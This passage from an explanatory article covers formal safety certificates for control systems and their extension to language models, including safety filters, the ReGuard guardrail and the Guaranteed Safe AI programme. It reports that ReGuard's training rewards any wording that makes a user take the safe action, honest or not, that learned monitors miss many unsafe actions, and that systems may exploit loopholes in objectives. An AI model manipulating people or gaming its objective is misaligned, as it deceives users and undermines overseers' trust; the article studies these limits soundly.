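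In the same comparison, with a ten-minute limit, two pipelines that combined neural networks with solvers reached only two state variables, a third reached ten, and sum-of-squares programming reached 20. However, the 500-variable plant was linear, and an engineer can prove that a linear plant of that size is stable by solving a set of linear equations for a quadratic Lyapunov function. Zanotta and colleagues also used a function built from a fixed set of smooth terms instead of a neural network. The test shows that their searches remain practical as the number of variables grows, but it provides little evidence about how well they work on hard nonlinear plants.

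The method for monotone plants gains the most because it makes the strongest assumption. A plant is *monotone* if raising any state variable or input never lowers any variable at the next step. Road traffic is an example, since extra cars now don't lead to fewer cars later. Raising a variable must also never make an unsafe state safe, which holds if the unsafe set is "more than 40 cars on any section".

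Suppose that every section of a motorway starts with at most five cars. The worst case is then five cars on every section and the heaviest possible inflow. If a simulation of that case stays below 40 cars for an hour, every other permitted case does too. One simulation therefore replaces a search through all combinations, which would be enormous because a box with 1,000 variables has 2¹⁰⁰⁰ corners alone.

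The barrier function extends this argument from an hour to all future time. Alavi and colleagues proved that a monotone plant with such an unsafe set is safe if and only if it has a barrier function that is itself monotone. They therefore train a network that can only be monotone. To check a cell, they look only at its highest and lowest corners, because every other state lies between them. Their largest test, a network of coupled oscillators based on a power grid model, had 13,659 state variables and took 13,666 simulator queries.

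They argue that the assumption loses little generality, because any plant can be embedded in a larger monotone one. The embedding tracks an upper and a lower limit for each variable, and those limits can be useless. For example, a plant with two state variables is stable if its state rotates by 45 degrees and shrinks by 10 per cent at every step. But if we know only that both variables lie between −1 and 1, the next values can be as large as 0.9 × 1.414 = 1.27. The limits grow by 27 per cent a step while the real state shrinks. The method is therefore very useful for traffic, queues and some power networks, but much less so for a walking robot.

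### The model and the machine

A certificate's proof covers only the equations or simulator that the verifier used, so it may not apply to a real machine that behaves differently. Dawson and colleagues include hardware among their case studies, but the 2026 tests described here all used equations or a simulator.

An engineer who knows how wrong the model can be can include the error in the check. In the worked example with V = a + 2.5b, suppose an unmodelled push can change each variable's rate by up to 0.05. V has slopes of 1 and 2.5, so the push can raise it at a rate of up to 0.175. V is then guaranteed to fall only where a + 0.5b is above 0.175, and the certificate proves only that the state ends up where V is at most 0.875. This bound is loose, since x₁ actually settles within 0.15 of zero and x₂ within 0.05. If the push can exceed 0.057, the certificate proves nothing useful about the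 square.

Wei and colleagues add this error term to the training loss, so the network learns a V that allows for the error. They stress that their method doesn't certify an unknown plant. Someone has to supply a bound on the model's error, and the guarantee holds only if that bound is correct. Adaptive control and safety filters also depend on this kind of prior knowledge. The dependence is a serious objection to claims that a learned controller is safe without qualification, but it applies equally to a Lyapunov function found by hand.

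### Measuring the state

The certificates above also assume that the controller can measure every state variable exactly. A real machine may have only a camera or a few noisy sensors, and must estimate its state from them. Estimation can make a feedback loop fragile, as in Doyle's 1978 example.

An engineer can certify the estimator along with the controller by treating the estimation error as part of the state, but that can double the number of variables. A quadrotor that moves in a vertical plane has six, and Wei and colleagues' program took more than eight minutes to check that V decreases. Doubling that to 12 would give the quadrotor more variables than any nonlinear plant in the table except the monotone ones. A camera makes certification harder still, because the proof would need a model of what the camera sees.

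### The size of the certified region

A certificate can be valid and still cover too few starting states to be useful. The plant in the worked example is stable from every starting state, and V falls throughout the square, but the proof works only for states that can't leave the square. The largest contour of V that fits inside the square is a + 2.5b = 1, which encloses 20 per cent of the area. From the corner (1, 1), x₁ rises at first, which takes the state out of the square and into a region where nobody has checked V.

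This affects Hyperlyve, which checks a whole box. Yarbrough and colleagues say that the certified volume is typically much larger than with methods that report a region of attraction, but the two aren't directly comparable. For the plant with no polynomial Lyapunov function, one of their boxes has a corner at (10, 10). From there x₁ first rises at a rate of 90 and reaches about 8,100 before it comes back, and a check inside the box can't prove that it returns.

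Better training can enlarge the region. Wei and colleagues reward networks whose values are nearly equal along the edge of the region, so a contour can follow the edge closely. For a pendulum subject to disturbances, their certified region covered 72 to 75 per cent of the states they considered, compared with 29 per cent for the method of Chang, Roohi and Gao and 23 per cent for a linear-quadratic regulator.

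Older methods can still do better on small problems. Zanotta and colleagues compared several methods on an oscillator with two state variables, where the true region of attraction is known. Sum-of-squares programming certified 95 per cent of that region. Their own statistical check certified 83 per cent with the same function, and 37 per cent with the simpler function they used for larger plants.

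### Controllers that keep learning

Each of these certificates applies to only one fixed controller. If a robot keeps learning after its controller is certified, the new policy needs a new certificate, which might take seconds or a day to produce. Proofs in adaptive control, by contrast, cover the learning itself.

One solution is to certify the plant instead of the policy. The verifier then has to show that every state has a permitted action that satisfies the barrier condition. An engineer can put the resulting barrier function into a safety filter, and the policy can then keep learning without a new certificate. Cao and colleagues note that an earlier neural method checks this kind of condition, while LLM2Cert checks one specific controller. The earlier method certified four of the eight benchmark plants it supports, and all four certificates passed the strict conditions.

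## Control theory applied to language models

A safety filter checks the actions a policy proposes, regardless of how the policy chose them, so in principle it could supervise a large language model. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024) propose this in *Human-AI Safety*. They criticize current safety methods for language models for mostly evaluating outputs one at a time, even though the harm an output does depends on how people respond to it.

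Bajcsy and Fisac give the example of a child who asks a chatbot for help preparing food. Telling the child to take a bowl is harmless at that moment, but the child may choose a metal bowl and later put it in the microwave. A filter that looked ahead would change "a bowl" to "a microwave-safe bowl". They compare this to a car that has to brake well before it reaches stopped traffic.

The case for applying control theory to language models assumes that a conversation, or a run in which a model operates a website or a machine, is a dynamical system whose state a program can represent. It also assumes that someone can specify which states count as failures, and that a filter can correct the model's actions before the system reaches one of those states.

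### A conversation as a dynamical system

*A New Perspective On AI Safety Through Control Theory Methodologies* (Ullrich, Zimmer and colleagues, 2025) gives a reason to doubt the first premise. It proposes that engineers analyse AI systems as they analyse plants, starting from general definitions of stability and robustness, and it begins by sorting the systems by memory. A *dynamic* system has an internal memory that each input updates, so its behaviour depends on earlier inputs. Transformers, the networks behind today's language models, are not dynamic in this sense because their output depends only on the current input.

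That is correct for the network, but a conversation puts the network in a loop, because each reply becomes part of the next input. If x is the transcript so far, u the model's reply and w the user's answer, the next state is x, u and w joined end to end. This is a dynamical system with the transcript as its memory, and w is the only unknown in its equation. An agent that saves notes and reads them in later sessions would probably count as dynamic even by Ullrich and colleagues' definition.

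The first premise holds, but much of control theory doesn't carry over to language models. A transcript only grows, so it has no equilibrium to return to and a Lyapunov function has nothing obvious to measure. Methods for keeping a system out of an unsafe set fit better, but they often rely on smoothness. Berkenkamp and colleagues' proof, for example, assumes dynamics without sudden jumps, whereas adding the word "not" to a text can reverse an instruction.

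### What serves as the state

The transcript also leaves out most of what determines whether someone comes to harm, such as the user's health, savings and intentions. Bajcsy and Fisac therefore divide the state into three parts: the world, the person's internal state, and the AI's internal state, which might be a neural network's encoding of the conversation. A filter has access only to the AI's internal state, so they define failure in terms of that state. The filter must keep the AI out of every internal state in which it assesses that a failure may have occurred.

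Defining the filter's safety requirement in terms of the encoding makes the problem well defined but weakens the result. Suppose a chatbot recommends a peanut dish to someone who has never mentioned an allergy, and the person falls ill and stops typing. If nothing in the encoding registers possible harm, the filter has still met its requirement. A control engineer can also lack a sensor for an important variable, but can use the plant's equations to calculate whether the available sensors determine the state, a property called *observability*. Nobody has such equations for a chatbot's users, so the same calculation can't be done for them.

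Perrier (2025), in *Out of Control*, applies control theory to the model's training as well. Perrier argues that alignment research, which tries to make AI systems act as people intend, relies too much on observations of particular models and lacks a common account of how different safeguards interact. The proposed remedy is a stack of ten layers, from hardware up to regulation, with control theory as the shared language. A worked example links two of the layers. Training changes the model's weights by a chosen update u:

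w(t+1) = w(t) − u(t) + noise.

A safety score, such as one for toxicity, is a fixed linear function of the weights plus noise. A Kalman filter estimates the weights from this score, and a linear-quadratic regulator keeps them near a target.

Perrier calls this a toy model but also says that the combination provably has the lowest expected cost. That claim fails once there are two weights. If the score is y = w₁ + w₂, noise that raises w₁ by 1 and lowers w₂ by 1 leaves it unchanged. The Kalman filter cannot detect such drift, so its error tends to grow without limit. A developer could avoid this by reading the weights directly. Choosing the target is harder, because nobody knows which weights would make a language model safe.

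Perrier anticipates the objection that language models are too large and nonlinear for control theory, and replies that the field has methods for uncertain systems and that approximate models can still yield safety bounds. Approximate models can yield such bounds if the size of the approximation error is known, as Wei and colleagues' certificates require. Perrier also addresses the objection that a system may exploit loopholes in any formal objective, answering that this problem affects every method based on optimisation. This is a fair defence of control theory, but it does not solve the problem of writing the objective, which Perrier hopes worst-case methods will help with.

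### Who decides what counts as failure

Bajcsy and Fisac distinguish human values, which an AI should serve as well as it can, from human needs, which it must never violate. Only needs belong in the failure set, and Bajcsy and Fisac describe four ways for a system to learn them.

| | Stated | Unstated |
|---|---|---|
| Shared by everyone | Rules that designers build in | Common sense, such as not electrocuting people |
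| Particular to one person | A user reports a severe allergy | The system notices that a topic distresses a user |

Bajcsy and Fisac suggest asking a language model for common-sense judgments about harm. They showed GPT-4 a conversation in which a chatbot explained to a child how to make popcorn, and asked whether the child might have been harmed. GPT-4 answered that the bowl might not be microwave-safe and that steam could build up under the plate covering it. They call this evidence anecdotal. It is also one-sided, because a model asked to look for possible harm can find some in almost any conversation, and a usable specification must also allow harmless conversations.

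### A guardrail that looks ahead

Bajcsy, Fisac and four others then built a filter of this kind in *From Refusal to Recovery* (Pandya, Bland et al., 2025). They begin by observing that most guardrails for language models can only block an output. If a model is steering a car towards an obstacle, for example, blocking its next command does not stop the car.

ReGuard is a guardrail made by further training Llama-3.2-1B, a small language model, with reinforcement learning. From a text description of the situation, it estimates the proposed action's safety value, which, as in reachability analysis, is the smallest future safety margin. If the estimate is zero or below, ReGuard substitutes its own action.

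One of the three test tasks was online shopping, where the cart had to be within a $50 budget at checkout. If the cart holds items at $30, $20, $15 and $10, and the agent has time to remove only one, any removal lowers the total, but only removing the $30 item avoids failure. That leaves $45, while removing any other item leaves at least $55. In the actual test, the agent could remove at most five items. ReGuard succeeded from seven of eight starting carts, compared with five for the same model before training. GPT-4o, a much larger general model, also succeeded from seven.

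The driving test was larger. A simulated car had to pass obstacles without leaving the road, and each system chose every action itself.

| System | Reached the goal safely | Failed |
|---|---|---|
| Learned filter with access to the exact state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard, from text | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Policy trained on a language model's safety judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
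| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

Working from the text description therefore lowered ReGuard's score by about eight percentage points, which is good evidence that a filter can work from text when the text contains the relevant facts. The third row shows how much the labels matter, since the same training method reached 81.9 per cent when the filter with the exact state supplied them. The comparison with the two general models is less informative, because GPT-5 had little chance to reason and newer models have since replaced both.

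Pandya and colleagues also used ReGuard to supervise three other language models as they drove, without retraining it for each, and it gave the highest success rate with all three. They compared it with a classifier based on Llama Guard, a widely used guardrail, which they trained to recognise actions that would cause a crash at the next step. The classifier had the lowest failure rate, but only because the simulation ended whenever it flagged an action. Adding a recovery policy hardly improved its success rate, because by the time it flagged an action the car could often no longer avoid the obstacle.

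In the third task, ReGuard gave spoken-style advice to a driver played by another language model. With advice, the share of runs in which the driver reached the goal safely rose from 44.9 to 64.2 per cent. For a second driver, who followed only urgent advice, it rose from 26.4 to 41.6 per cent. Pandya and colleagues supplied the correct steering action in the prompt, so the task tested whether ReGuard could get the driver to take it. With the second driver, ReGuard's messages stressed the danger and put the action in capitals. That is reasonable in a car, but the training objective rewards any wording that produces the safe outcome, honest or not. Bajcsy and Fisac had already warned that systems able to plan around a user's reactions could manipulate people.

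### What a learned safety value guarantees

Bajcsy and Fisac prove that if the fallback policy is safe at the start, a filter like this one keeps the system out of the failure set whatever the task policy proposes. The proof depends on a monitor that correctly predicts whether the fallback can still maintain safety after each action, and on people acting within the range of behaviour the designers allowed for.

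ReGuard's monitor does not meet the first condition. It flagged 56 per cent of the driving actions from which ReGuard's own recovery policy then failed, and passed the rest as safe. The learned filter with the exact state also failed in 13.2 per cent of runs, although some of those may have started in states where no action could prevent failure. The theorem therefore gives no assurance about ReGuard itself, but it is still useful to designers because it shows that they most need to reduce the monitor's missed warnings.

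Bajcsy and Fisac accept that learned filters will probably offer only statistical assurances for the foreseeable future. Obtaining these for rare failures takes many tests. To be 95 per cent confident that fewer than one conversation in a million ends in serious harm, a developer needs about three million test conversations with no failures. Bajcsy and Fisac put ChatGPT's weekly users in 2023 at 100 million. If each had one conversation a week, a failure rate of one in a million would still mean about 100 failures a week. The calculation also assumes that the tests resemble real use, which is not true when people deliberately try to provoke failures.

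Without known dynamics, an engineer cannot do much better, because a verifier has no equations to check and nobody can calculate how large an error the filter would tolerate. ReGuard avoided the problem by training in simulators that reported every collision and every overspent budget. The simulated car had only three state variables, so an engineer could have computed its safe set on a grid of a million points. Pandya and colleagues acknowledge that reliable simulators do not yet exist for many tasks people give language models. They also trained each guardrail for one fixed definition of failure.

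An agent could instead learn a model of its surroundings. *Foundation World Models for Agents that Learn, Verify, and Adapt Reliably* (2026) proposes that agents build a simplified symbolic version of what they learn, so that a verifier can check it, and that they measure how far this version departs from the original. *Towards Safe World Models* (Yu, 2026), a survey of 163 works, warns that safety cannot be inferred from predictive accuracy. A model that is right about 99.9 per cent of actions may be wrong about the few that cause disasters, and a planner searching for high reward may be especially likely to choose those.

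### Guaranteed safe AI

The most ambitious plan to extend proofs to AI in general came from a group of 17 researchers that included Yoshua Bengio and Stuart Russell. Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, argue that testing can find failures but cannot show that none remain, and that powerful AI should meet standards like those for aircraft and nuclear plants. They call a system *guaranteed safe* if it comes with a quantitative guarantee built from three parts:

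- a world model, which describes mathematically how the system's outputs affect its surroundings;
- a safety specification, which defines the acceptable effects;
- a verifier, which proves that the system meets the specification in the world model, or bounds the probability that it doesn't.

A neural certificate already relies on a world model (the plant's equations), a safety specification (the unsafe set) and a verifier (the solver). Dalrymple and colleagues want the same three components for systems whose surroundings include people, economies and living things. They rank possible world models by how much safety each would offer. Black-box simulators trained on data rank near the bottom, causal models fully audited by human experts rank higher, and models proved consistent with the laws of physics rank higher still.

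Researchers who apply control theory to language models acknowledge that safety is hard to specify, because whether a chatbot's advice is harmful depends on countless facts about the world. A designer could instead require that the chatbot never give advice it believes to be harmful, but would then need a way to find out what the chatbot believes.

The world model may be wrong, and the guarantee can account for this. If the model errs with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that is provably safe for n steps in the model is safe in reality with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. Over 1,000 steps, the guaranteed probability of safety is only about 37 per cent if ε is one in a thousand, but about 99.9 per cent if ε is one in a million. The value of ε has to come from evidence about the world, not from the proof.

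### Objections and replies

Andrew Dickson argues in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs apply to systems of symbols and never to the physical world. Engineers used formal verification on the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars, but they proved only that the program was free of certain internal faults. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one analysis software accounts for a fifth of the risk, so the proof did not address the other four fifths.

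Dickson also doubts that anyone can build the models. To prove that a new virus is harmless, one would have to simulate a human body, which has some 36 trillion cells. In 2022 a leading simulation covered one very simple cell for 20 minutes. Misinformation may be even harder to model, since nobody knows in advance who will read a chatbot's answer or what they will do with it. One commenter replied that the proposals address narrower questions, such as whether a DNA synthesiser can make any pathogen on a given list. This is a good answer for the synthesiser, but it doesn't help with misinformation because nobody can write a similar list for it.

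*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI*, by one of the proposal's co-authors, replies more generally that a model doesn't have to be exact if it is a *sound overapproximation*, meaning that it allows for everything that could really happen. For example, to prove that a machine will not overheat, it is enough to know that the temperature stays below 50 degrees. Robust control relies on the same idea. If the real system leaves the predicted range, a monitor can hand over to a simpler backup controller, so each proof has to cover only a short period.

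The reply is convincing for machines, but allowing for more possibilities leaves less room to act, as with the safety filter at the wall, and this problem grows quickly when people are involved. If a model allows for everything a reader might do with a chatbot's answer, it includes someone misusing a bread recipe to hurt a guest with an allergy, so the verifier would have to reject the recipe. Bajcsy and Fisac let designers exclude reckless behaviour from the model. The chatbot can then be useful, but the guarantee no longer covers reckless users.

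Zac Hatfield-Dodds, who maintains a popular software testing tool, raises two further objections in the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*. The first is that even a small language model has billions of parameters, far more than verification tools can handle. Dalrymple and colleagues can avoid this by checking each output instead of the network. The second is that a world model only moves the problem, because someone still has to show that the model matches reality. Hatfield-Dodds would rather spend the time asking directly what could go wrong.

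Dalrymple and colleagues respond that every safety method relies on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit so others can examine them. This is an advantage when experts know the subject well enough to spot a mistake. They also argue that an AI able to carry out complicated dangerous plans would show that accurate world models are possible. This argument is less persuasive, because an AI can carry out a plan by predicting one course of events well enough, while a safety proof has to cover every course of events that the AI's actions might start.

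### Where the programme stands in 2026

The main attempt to build such a system is Safeguarded AI, a programme of the Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British public funding body. Dalrymple was the programme's first director. One part of the programme was to develop mathematical tools for modelling and verification, and another was to develop specialised AI systems that would use them. In June 2025, DevelopmentAid's *Safeguarded AI Programme* (2025) listed a call worth £18 million for a single team to lead the second part.

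Five months later, ARIA announced that the programme would put its effort into a broader set of tools. *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025) explains that general AI models had advanced so fast that the programme no longer needed to invest in specialised ones. LLM2Cert, which uses a general language model to write proofs in Lean, supports that reasoning. ARIA (2026) reports that Dalrymple had handed the programme over to Nora Ammann by the end of April 2026 and stayed on as technical adviser.

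The first applications will probably be in cybersecurity and microelectronics, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. Programs and circuits are much easier to model than people or viruses because engineers design them and write down the rules they are supposed to follow. ARIA attributes its new direction to progress in AI, not to its critics. Even so, the programme is now starting with the kind of system for which Dickson agrees proofs work.
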